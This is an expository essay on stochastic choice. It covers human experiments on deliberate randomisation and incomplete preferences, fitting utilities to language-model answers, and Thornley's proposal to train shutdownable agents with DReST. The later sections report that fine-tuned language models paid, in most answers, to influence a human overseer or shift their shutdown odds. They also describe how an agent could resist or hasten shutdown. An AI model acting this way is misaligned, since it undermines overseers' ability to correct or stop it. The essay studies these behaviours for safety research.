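In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same questions repeatedly. Each question offered two lotteries, and each lottery paid one of four amounts with equal chances. Some questions were easy because one lottery was clearly better. In the hard questions, neither lottery was clearly better. One offered a choice between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. The students saw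 no results until the end, so they had nothing to gain by experimenting. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, which removed the incentive to spread risk by varying their answers.

When other questions came between the three repetitions, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71 per cent when the repetitions came in a row and the instructions told them so. Nearly all the changes were on hard questions. The students also saw each question once with the option of paying one token for a coin flip, and 29 per cent bought at least one flip.

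Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most people vary their answers on purpose. They reason that a person's mood and information should not change between identical questions asked in a row, so only deliberate randomisation would explain varied answers to them. In their experiment, 61 per cent of students varied their answers both when the repetitions were spread out and when they came in a row. Another 23 per cent varied them only when the repetitions were spread out, which fits a randomly drawn utility or a noisy process of deliberation, and 6 per cent never varied them. In a questionnaire, 79 per cent of those who had varied their answers in a row said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge.

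Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Their data don't rule out a model in which utility receives a new shock at every question, even when the person knows the question is a repeat. Thompson sampling has that structure, because it draws a new hypothesis every time. The coin flips are better evidence of a wish to randomise, because a person who draws an expected-utility ranking would never buy one. However, most of the students didn't buy a flip.

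Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute the conclusion. On their account, the brain computes values with noise, so people choose more consistently when two options are further apart in value. They call this strength of preference. They also found a flaw in the earlier design. The lotteries differed in expected value by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy questions and by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard ones, so the hard questions may have been hard only because the options were close in value.

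Their first experiment covered the middle of the range. At the University of Zurich, 103 participants faced 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, with the repetitions spread out. Inconsistency rose steadily as the estimated utilities got closer. The participants then saw each pair once more and chose an urn holding four balls, each of which stood for one of the two lotteries. This let them ask for any mixture in quarters, the same mixtures that four separate choices can produce. They asked for a mixture containing both lotteries in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. If people's inconsistency were a way of carrying out the mixtures they want, their four earlier choices should match the mixture they asked for, but this happened in only 15 per cent of those cases.

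That comparison is slightly unfair to the deliberate account, because someone who wants an even mixture and tosses a mental coin at each of the four questions will choose each lottery exactly twice only 37.5 per cent of the time. But with independent mental coins, about 41 per cent of the 945 cases should still have matched, far more than the 15 per cent that did, so the deliberate account still fits the data poorly. More strikingly, in 61 per cent of the cases where people asked for a mixture, they had taken the same lottery all four times when choosing directly. Mental coins would have produced that in about 25 per cent of cases.

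Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then changed the stakes and the price of randomising. In an online experiment with 225 people, halving every payout brought the options closer together in value and raised the use of a free coin flip from 4.66 to 5.48 per cent of choices, a small increase in the direction they had predicted. In another experiment, 221 people used the coin in 11.89 per cent of choices when it was free and 4.48 per cent when they had to pay for it, and 165 of them never paid for a flip.

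Noise in the value of each option can't be the whole explanation, because people are rarely inconsistent when one option is better whatever happens. Only 4 of the 103 participants in Zurich were inconsistent when choosing between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103, although the difference in utility is small. Thompson sampling is similarly consistent, since it always chooses the 0.61 machine over the 0.60 machine. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest a version of the noise explanation in which the noise affects a person's attitude to risk, so that every draw favours the option that is better whatever happens.

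The two groups disagree less than they first appear to. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people want to randomise when an experimenter gives them an obvious way to do so, and they call the in-a-row result convincing evidence of this. They also point out that announcing the repetitions may suggest to participants that the experimenter expects varied answers. But they deny that a wish to randomise explains the ordinary inconsistency seen when a question is repeated without warning.

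Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether people like the mixtures they make. He recruited 900 people online across three versions of the experiment. In the main version, participants used a slider to mix two lotteries in steps of a tenth. Later they had to mix their own mixture with one of the lotteries it came from. Anyone who chose the original mixture as the best option available should put all the weight on it in the second task. Someone with a noisy preference for one lottery should lean towards that lottery both times.

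Among the people who had made a true mixture and answered both questions, 14.8 per cent of responses were consistent with liking the mixture and 75.7 per cent with a noisy preference. The noisy account allows many more responses, and Adeney calculates that random answers would have fitted it between 60 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a liking for mixtures. His results are therefore strong evidence against a taste for mixtures and only moderate evidence for noise. They also fit poorly with the students who told Agranov and Ortoleva that they were hedging, although people may hedge across several answers and still not recognise or want the combined lottery when they see it.

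### Letting people decline to choose

Deferral tests are a direct way to look for gaps in preferences, but an experimenter who pays for choices must still give something to a person who defers. If that something is a coin flip, people who like coin flips will say they can't decide.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided this by never paying for the comparison itself. They asked 1,000 people online to compare gambles, most of which depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from the comparisons they did make and predicted what they would want in a question they had never seen. Their payment depended on that prediction.

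In the main sample, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only 2 to 3 per cent of comparisons. When the same people had to choose, 94 per cent reversed at least one strict preference they had stated elsewhere. Counting each reversal as an unreported incomplete preference raises the share of incomplete comparisons to 16 per cent. This count is generous, because noisy but complete preferences would also produce reversals. Nielsen and Rigotti's best reason for including reversals is that the questions where some people reversed were largely the ones where others said they didn't know.

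Most of these gaps don't seem to come from uncertainty about the odds. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent reported a gap, compared with 42 per cent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told a new group the exact probability, the share reporting a gap stayed the same. A Thompson sampler would lose its apparent gap once someone told it the unknown machine's rate, so most of the gaps Nielsen and Rigotti measured are probably a different phenomenon.

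Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl's experiment, published in 2019, is closer to the slot machines because the participants didn't know the odds. They could bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition, take a lottery with a known chance of winning, or choose a random mixture of the two. The lottery's chance of winning varied, so the choices revealed the range over which each person chose to mix. The second part measured how much people would pay to mix. Someone with complete preferences who mixes over a whole range must like mixing and should be willing to pay for it, so Cettolin and Riedl took a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences. According to Adeney, about 16 per cent of participants behaved in a way consistent with both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomisation. Someone who valued mixing at less than the smallest possible fee would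 also pay nothing, so the test can't distinguish a slight liking for mixing from no liking at all.

Halevy and colleagues built on this design. Their participants bet on which of two shapes had the larger area, so everyone wanted the same thing and only their beliefs could be imprecise. Each person answered three questions. In the first two, one for each shape, they stated what known chance of winning would be as good as a bet on that shape, and they could answer with an interval. If a randomly drawn chance fell inside the interval, a fair toss decided whether they got that chance or the bet. In the third, they chose one of the two bets or a mix of both.

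An expected utility maximiser gives a single number for each bet, with the two adding up to 1, and mixes the bets only if both numbers are 0.5. Suppose someone instead reports an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for each bet and then asks for an even mixture of the two. The even mixture wins half the time whichever shape is larger, so this person seems to think a known 0.5 chance of winning is at least as good as the left bet. Yet when offered the left bet or a 0.54 chance of winning, they ask for a toss between the two. Halevy and colleagues show that this pattern is inconsistent even with very general models of complete preferences that allow hedging. Many choices in their data fitted expected utility, but the choices that did not fit it were often inconsistent with the general models too.

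A Thompson sampler that drew one hypothesis per question would give a different pattern. Each hypothesis it drew would favour one option, so it would report a single number and never ask for a toss, though its two numbers might not add up to 1 if they came from separate draws. Halevy and colleagues similarly observe that in Karni's model, where impulses settle the choices people can't make by comparison, choices look random to an outsider but the person never wants to randomise.

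These results may not contradict Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that imprecise tastes matter more than imprecise beliefs, because the experiments differed. Halevy and colleagues excluded differences in taste by design, and judging the area of irregular shapes may be harder than guessing how often a dictionary picks a verb. Halevy and colleagues also object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honest answers are in participants' interest, and that participants couldn't teach the algorithm that they wanted to randomise.

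In other experiments, people could put off the decision. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. For most of those who sometimes deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the choices better than ordinary utility maximisation did. Halevy and colleagues object to deferral evidence in general, because people may wait if they like flexibility or hope to work out what they want.

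Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, found that people work out what they want even without new information. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each. Participants got no feedback and could defer choosing at a small expected cost. By the last round, 40 per cent of them chose as expected utility maximisers with strict preferences would, nearly twice the share in the first round. Few people deferred, and those who did mostly did so on the more difficult menus.

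About a quarter of the participants made all 75 decisions in line with a stable, complete ranking, and around half of those rankings included at least one tie. So ties can account for all the varied answers of roughly one participant in eight. Agranov and Ortoleva had dismissed indifference as an explanation because exact ties should be rare, and learning because 71 per cent of their students were still inconsistent late in the session. Dohmen and Gerasimou's results suggest that some of what looks like a wish to randomise is tie-breaking, and that some disappears with practice. The effect of practice would be hard to detect in an experiment that shows each question only three times.

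### Fitting a utility to a language model's answers

Language models normally sample each token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities. Any record of a model's choices is therefore a table of choice probabilities, and has the same problems of interpretation as other such tables.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used answers of this sort to ask whether language models have coherent values. They gave a model descriptions of two states of the world, asked which it preferred, and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated each comparison with the options in both orders and turned the answers into a proportion. Then they fitted a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

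P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The formula fitted the answers of more capable models better. Those models also gave more decisive answers, with fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the growing decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness.

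The fit can't support that reading, because the formula would return a complete ranking even for an agent that had none. Its means are ordinary numbers, so they rank every pair of outcomes. In the slot machine example, suppose the two known machines have mean utilities equal to their payout rates, 0.61 and 0.60, with almost no variance, and the unknown machine has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The formula then reproduces all three of the Thompson sampler's two-way choices: 0.61 over 0.60 every time, and the known machines over the unknown one 61 and 60 per cent of the time. It ranks the unknown machine last, whereas Ok and Tserenjigmid's incompleteness test finds a gap in the ranking from the same choice frequencies.

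Suppose mint and mint choc chip ice cream have small variances, with a slightly higher mean for mint choc chip, and pistachio has a mean between them and a very large variance. The formula then predicts that mint choc chip beats mint nearly always, while pistachio splits about evenly with each of them. A preference gap can therefore show up as a large fitted variance. Someone looking for gaps in a model's answers could start with the outcomes that have the largest σ, improve them slightly, and see whether the split changes.

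Decisiveness is also a poor measure of completeness because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but answers 50–50 throughout. A Thompson sampler is 99 per cent decisive between a 0.99 machine and the unknown one, even though the incompleteness test finds a gap there. The two-answer format also removes the response that Nielsen and Rigotti's participants used to report gaps. "I don't know" could easily be added to the prompt, but the model would lose nothing by giving or withholding that answer, whereas the human experiments depended on payment to make answers meaningful.

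Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, went some way towards giving models' choices consequences. They compared the preferences models stated with the choices they made in a virtual environment where options carried costs and rewards. The two often agreed, more so for some models than others. But on a separate questionnaire about well-being, the models' answers changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, likewise found that leading models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with how the questions were presented.

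Order effects are the simplest instability of this kind, and averaging over the two orders hides them. Suppose one model always answers A, whichever outcome A stands for, while another chooses each outcome half the time in each order. Averaged over both orders, each model chooses each outcome half the time. The fitted utilities would therefore show a near-tie for both, although position fully determines the first model's answers. Reporting the two orders separately would distinguish the two models.

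### Temperature and the answer distribution

Some of the variation in a model's answers comes from a setting called temperature, which the user can often choose. If a model gives answer A probability p at temperature 1 and B is the only alternative, then at temperature T it answers A with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T)).

With p = 0.6, this comes to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2. As T approaches 0, the model always answers A, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. An experimenter can therefore make the same model look perfectly decisive or almost indifferent by changing only the temperature. The split at temperature 1 is more informative. Where a developer makes the token probabilities available, an experimenter can read it without sampling any answers.

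In practice, even temperature 0 can leave some variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. The variation came from rounding error that depended on how many other requests the server was processing at the same time, not from what the model represents about the options.

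Even without the effects of temperature and hardware, the 60–40 split could reflect either a near-tie or a gap. It could also be a forecast, since developers first train these models to predict human text, and a model might give A a probability of 0.6 because about 60 per cent of writers would have said A. Sweetening is a reasonable next test. If the split barely moves when A improves, a near-tie is unlikely, but a model that ignored the improvement would give the same result, so researchers should first check that the model reliably picks the improved A over the original.

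A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may argue for A in 60 per cent of runs and for B in the rest, and the reasoning may make the final answer almost certain. The probability of A at the last token is then close to 0 or 1 in every run, and only repeated runs show the split. The temperature formula no longer applies to the final answer, because temperature also affects every token of the reasoning. Such a model resembles a Thompson sampler in one respect, since it settles on a line of argument partly by chance and then acts on it consistently.

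Unlike a person, a model asked the same question in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers, so at a fixed setting its answers are independent draws and can't show a plan to mix. To reproduce Agranov and Ortoleva's in-a-row test, the experimenter has to repeat the question within one conversation and announce the repetition. If the answers were independent and p = 0.6, all three would agree 28 per cent of the time. They would agree less often if the model was deliberately spreading its answers. A tendency to copy what was already in the conversation would make them agree more often, and could mask a tendency to mix.

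## Agents trained to choose at random

Thompson sampling chooses at random to handle uncertainty about which machine pays more. Thornley instead wants AI agents to choose at random so that they have no preference about how long they run.

### Why an agent shouldn't care how long it runs

*The Shutdown Problem* looks for preferences that would make an agent useful and also willing to let people turn it off. Developers could try to make the agent want whatever its users want, or make it averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley expects them to try both, and offers his own proposal in case both fail. He worries that these targets depend on complicated facts about people. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work isn't, because of what the user wants. The length of a run is much easier to observe, so trainers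 who base rewards on it are less likely to reward the wrong thing.

An agent that wanted to run for longer might resist shutdown. One that wanted to stop sooner might misbehave on purpose so that someone would switch it off. Thornley therefore wants an agent with neither preference. Because exact ties between short and long runs would be too fragile, he proposes incomplete preferences of a particular shape, which he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown, roughly one possible life of the agent. An agent satisfies POST if it meets two conditions:

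1. It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

The first condition lets the agent be useful, though it doesn't require the agent to have the right preferences. One of Thornley's examples is an agent that ranks runs of equal length by how many paperclips it makes. If the proposal works, even that agent will let people shut it down.

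### From POST to preferential gaps

Thornley defines a preference as choosing an option deterministically, and a lack of preference as choosing stochastically. These definitions don't distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by assuming that indifference is sensitive to every sweetening, meaning that if an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. This must be true if preferences are transitive.

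The proof uses three trajectories. Let s be a short run, and let l₁ and l₂ be long runs such that the agent prefers l₂ to l₁. The first condition of POST guarantees such a pair for at least one length. By the second condition, the agent lacks a preference between s and either long run. If it were indifferent between s and l₁, it would prefer l₂ to s, because it prefers l₂ to l₁. If it were indifferent between s and l₂, it would prefer s to l₁ for the same reason. The second condition rules out both of these preferences. So there is a gap between s and each long run, and the agent's preferences are incomplete.

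The slot machines give the same pattern, with the unknown machine in place of s, the 0.60 machine in place of l₁ and the 0.61 machine in place of l₂. On its first pull, a Thompson sampler always takes the 0.61 machine over the 0.60 machine, but picks at random between the unknown machine and either of them. By the same definitions and proof, it has gaps too. They are nearly as wide as the ones Thornley wants. He calls the gaps in POST global because no improvement to a long run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one. The sampler's gap closes only when the known machine's rate reaches 0 or 1.

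The definitions therefore put two different kinds of agent in the same class. One has no preference between shorter and longer runs, while the other seeks payouts but is uncertain where to find them. The difference matters for shutdown if the two respond differently to a chance to influence what happens.

### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training would tend to teach an agent to prefer whichever length earns more reward. Thornley and his co-authors replace the ordinary reward with one they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short runs, called mini-episodes, in copies of the same environment, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In their experiments the agent collects coins, and in mini-episode i the reward for a coin of value c is

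λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

- The fraction c/m is the ordinary reward, rescaled. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run both earn 1 before discounting.
- N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose this same length. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, each repetition lowers the reward.
- The number of available lengths is k, so (i−1)/k is how often the agent would have chosen each length by now if it had spread its choices evenly. This term is the same whichever length the agent picks next. It stops rewards from shrinking as the meta-episode goes on.

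Take λ = 0.9, two possible lengths, and an agent that always collects everything available. If its first run is long, the next two can go as follows:

| Lengths chosen | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, long, long | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 2.849 |
| long, long, short | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.111 | 3.060 |
| long, short, long | 1.000 | 1.054 | 1.000 | 3.054 |
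| long, short, short | 1.000 | 1.054 | 1.000 | 3.054 |

In the second row, for example, the agent chose no short runs before its third mini-episode, so N = 0, the exponent is 0 − 2/2 = −1, and the reward is 1/0.9 = 1.111. Sequences that begin with a short run give the same rewards with short and long swapped.

An agent that tosses a fair coin every time earns the average of the four totals, 3.004. That is better than repeating the same length, but an agent with a memory could earn 3.060 without randomising, by following the plan "long, long, short" in every meta-episode. The trainers therefore have to prevent the agent from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. It then has the same probability of running long in every mini-episode, and a deterministic rule would make it choose the same length every time. It does best by tossing a coin, like the forgetful player with two pulls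 and two machines.

Thornley points out that some deterministic policy is always among the best when an agent can always tell which state it is in, but that every optimal policy may be random when it can't. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is random under DReST in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode. Each policy that maximises expected return then chooses evenly between the available lengths and does as well as possible given each length.

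### Coins in small grids

They tested the reward on very simple agents that move around a grid of cells. In their main example, a run ends after four timesteps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end by four more. The coin to collect is worth 3 on a long run and 2 on a short one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the value of the coins collected. Each agent trained for 131,072 mini-episodes.

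Each agent gets two scores, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 for an agent that always picks the same length and 1 for an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths. Usefulness is the expected fraction of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

| Reward used in training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
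|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to a split of about 97 to 3, and the default agents nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the 3-coin if they had pressed it and the 2-coin if they hadn't.

The usefulness score favours DReST, because an agent loses nothing on it by choosing a short run with little to collect. If we ignore the discount for time, a DReST agent in this grid collects coins worth about 2.5 per run, while a default agent collects about 3. That difference would matter to a user who wants coins. Thornley and colleagues chose the definition deliberately, because a score based on total coins would reward a preference for long runs.

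These experiments also don't quite show the three choices from the proof. In one grid, the agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the long run with the coin worth 2 and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, they chose at random between long and short runs that each had a coin worth 1. Together, these choices show a gap, but the researchers trained different agents for each grid. They expected a single agent trained on all the grids to behave the same way.

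Dividing by m is difficult in practice because nobody will know the most that an advanced agent could achieve in a run of a given length. In another test, Thornley and his co-authors dropped the divisor and made the rewards unequal. One coin was worth 1, and the other, available at a different run length, was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. With λ at 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 bits whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. They conclude that trainers need to equalise the rewards only approximately, and that lowering λ would widen this range.

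Half a bit of entropy corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11 between two options. A tenfold difference in value can therefore greatly change how often an agent chooses each option while leaving the choice random. Thompson sampling can also favour one option heavily and still choose at random, since it picks a machine with a known success rate of 0.89 over an unknown one 89 per cent of the time. Under Thornley's definition, neither agent has a preference, though under a looser definition they might. The researchers trained new agents for each value of the coin instead of improving an option for agents they had already trained, so this isn't a sweetening test in the usual sense.

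Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved from lookup tables to neural networks and tested the agents in grids they had never seen. They trained the agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. The DReST agents scored 0.747 and 0.769 on neutrality, while both kinds of default agent scored 0.000. A score of 0.747 is roughly what a 79 to 21 split in every grid would give. More surprisingly, the DReST agents were also more useful in the new grids, scoring 0.742 with both algorithms, compared with 0.667 and 0.635 for the default agents. The default agents had done better in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice keeps an agent from fitting the training grids too closely, a known effect of other ways of adding randomness to training.

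### From random choice to refusing to pay

A coin-collecting agent in a grid knows exactly how long each run will be. Outside the grid, nothing an agent does makes an early or a late shutdown certain. Resisting shutdown might leave a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the first timestep and a 99 per cent chance at the second, while allowing it reverses those chances. POST concerns runs of known length, so it doesn't cover this choice. It would be bad if the agent chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown.

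Thornley and colleagues also want the agent to satisfy a condition called Neutrality, which is different from the score of the same name. Suppose option X is better than option Y given at least one length of run, and at least as good given every other length. An agent that satisfies Neutrality always chooses X, however the two options affect the chances of each length.

For example, suppose an agent has a 65 per cent chance of a short run, in which its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a long run, in which it would score 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but its work will then score 1 or 7. Spending the effort raises its expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. Neutrality rules this out, because the work would score two points lower at either length.

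Getting from POST to Neutrality takes several steps. The first is to show that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. It's tempting to think that a POST agent would have other preferences as well. Take an agent that wants money for its user and chooses among these plans, where the three states are equally likely:

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
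|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent prefers plan A to plan B in the first two states and has no preference between them in the third, which suggests that it prefers A overall. The same reasoning puts B above C, C above D, D above E, E above F and F above A, which is a cycle. Thornley and his co-authors assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycles, and that if it had any preferences between plans whose lengths only partly overlap, it would have preferences in cases like these. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent has no preferences between plans whose lengths only partly overlap. They also assume that when two lotteries have no lengths in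 common, the agent prefers one to the other only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

The argument depends mostly on the next step, a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Let X be a lottery over X₁, …, Xₙ and Y a lottery over Y₁, …, Yₙ, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xᵢ, weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, and strictly prefers at least one, then it prefers X to Y. In the example above, the Xᵢ are the runs that score 3 and 9, and the Yᵢ are the runs that score 1 and 7.

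Thornley and his co-authors give the example of an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which flavour to give away, and will bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to pay. It would be odd to toss a coin when you can choose freely, then pay to bias the coin when you can't. They say the same is true if the coin is already biased, because someone who wanted one option could have chosen it outright.

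They also prove that giving up points in this way is wasteful. Suppose the agent with the 65–35 chances always gives up the two points. Suppose also that it equally often gets a free choice between a short run that scores 3 and a long run that scores 9, and decides by tossing a fair coin. Over one situation of each kind, it expects 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 long runs. If it instead kept the two points and took the long run in 90 per cent of free choices, it would still expect 0.35 + 0.90 = 1.25 long runs.

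The proof is sound, but the better policy in it no longer chooses long and short runs with equal probability. An agent can avoid the waste either by no longer paying or by no longer choosing at random. If it always chose the long run, paying for it would no longer violate ILPACS. So if ordinary training punishes waste, it may push the agent towards preferring long runs, and DReST has to keep counteracting that.

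Thompson sampling shows more directly that an agent can choose at random and still pay to change the odds. Suppose a casino attendant tosses a fair coin to decide whether the agent pulls the 0.60 machine or the unknown one. If the agent lets the attendant cancel one payout in fifty, the attendant will bias the coin 90 to 10 towards the machine the agent names. On Thornley's definitions, the agent lacks a preference between the machines and prefers each machine without the cancellations, so under ILPACS it should refuse. The sampler draws a rate for the unknown machine and does what would be best if that rate were correct. It pays to favour the unknown machine if the drawn rate is above about 0.63, and the known machine if the rate is below about 0.57. With a flat prior, it pays 94 per cent of the time.

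This shows that ILPACS is a substantial extra assumption and that the reason for the random choice matters. The sampler randomises because it has a temporary opinion about which machine is better, and it will give something up to act on that opinion, whereas a POST agent is supposed to have no such opinion about the length of its run. The example doesn't refute the claim that advanced POST agents would satisfy ILPACS, because the sampler is wasteful on a single pull, and Thornley and his co-authors expect training to remove waste.

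The argument needs two more conditions. Under Maximality, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another on the menu, and it chooses stochastically among all the options that remain. Thompson sampling violates the requirement to choose stochastically when two machines share a coin, because it never picks the 0.4 machine from the full menu even though it prefers neither of the other machines to that one. The second condition is that for each way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better for at least one length and worse for none. That seems reasonable when resistance takes time or resources. If an agent could avoid shutdown without making its work worse at any length, or while improving it at every length, Neutrality wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

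Thornley also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probability of each run length, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. This determines what the agent does when an action helps a long run and harms a short one, a case that Neutrality leaves open. As Thornley notes, it also means that a POST agent's preferences are complete once it is deployed. The gaps in its preferences are between runs of different known lengths, which an agent outside a grid never gets to choose between.

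### Offering language models the chance to pay

Whether random choice leads to refusing to pay is partly an empirical question, and the results have changed during 2026. Cullen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. On 100 prompts that let it influence a human overseer, it did so 47 per cent of the time after DReST training, compared with 91 per cent after default training. Training that simply made every answer random would also be expected to produce this fall. A second version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the average probability of paying to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B.

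The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. In October 2026 they replaced the results with new experiments on four other models, three of them larger than the original two. The models wrote out reasoning before each answer and saw the options in varying orders. The training prompts asked them to choose between a short and a long run and between better and worse work. After DReST training, the models nearly always chose the better work, and their neutrality scores on new tasks were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with below 0.06 after default training. A model equally likely to choose either length would score about 0.90 on this test, because the researchers estimated each entropy from only eight answers.

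They then gave the models 500 prompts of the kind worked through above, in which paying makes the work worse at each length but raises the expected score. A further 300 prompts offered a smaller rise in expected score, between 0.25 and 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of answers that paid:

| Model | Main test: default | Main test: DReST | Small gain: default | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
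| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the figure for every model on both tests, though its training prompts involved neither paying nor uncertain shutdown. A general drift towards choosing at random doesn't seem to fully explain this. When paying also lowered the expected score, the DReST models paid in only 3 to 8 per cent of answers, and on the small-gain test two of them fell below 50 per cent, which such a drift can't produce.

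But an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never pay, and on the main test all four models still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more. The most random model, gpt-oss-20b, had the highest neutrality score but paid in 75 per cent of its answers, while Granite had the lowest score and paid in 66 per cent. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give little support to the idea that agents that choose randomly between lengths will also refuse to pay. The size of the gain shouldn't affect a neutral agent's choice to pay either, but it had a considerable effect on these models' choices. They look more like agents that still pursue a higher expected score, though somewhat less strongly than before.

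### The same agent as an expected utility maximiser

An agent trained to perfection with DReST also has a description without any gaps. Its policy maximises expected DReST return, so one can treat that return as its utility function and call it an expected utility maximiser with a poor memory. Mixing options normally gains such an agent nothing, but DReST return isn't linear in the probability q of running long, because the same q applies in every mini-episode. With two mini-episodes and λ = 0.9, the expected return is

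1 + 0.949[q² + (1−q)²] + 1.054[2q(1−q)],

which rises from 1.949 when q is 0 or 1 to 2.001 when q is one half. On this description, the agent has complete preferences over whole meta-episodes and tosses a coin because that is the best available way to vary its runs.

Thornley's general answer to worries about what an agent's preferences really are is that, for the purpose of building agents that allow shutdown, "our sole interest is the agent's behavior". If the agent never gives anything up to influence when it is shut down, it makes no difference to safety whether engineers describe its preferences as incomplete or attribute an unusual utility function to it. This is a good answer as long as the two descriptions predict the same behaviour, as they do in training.

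The two kinds of agent would behave differently if they could remember earlier runs. If a log showed that the last two runs were long, an agent that satisfied Neutrality would ignore it. An agent that had taken on DReST return as its goal would not, because in the worked example the third run is then worth 1.111 if it is short and 0.900 if it is long. It would give up as much as 19 per cent of its score to make the run short, and after two short runs it would give up as much to make the next one long. It would therefore be giving up score to hasten or delay shutdown, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

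Good behaviour in training can't show which of these goals an agent has learned. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would lead to optimal behaviour in training, and they construct a new setting in which most of those functions don't favour shutdown. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, and Thornley thinks training instils simple conditions more easily than complicated ones. "Toss a coin between lengths" is simpler than "keep the lengths balanced across runs", so he may well be right about DReST. An experimenter could test this by giving a DReST-trained model a record of its earlier runs and seeing whether it begins to alternate between lengths.

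## Whether random choice weakens the case that advanced agents maximise expected utility

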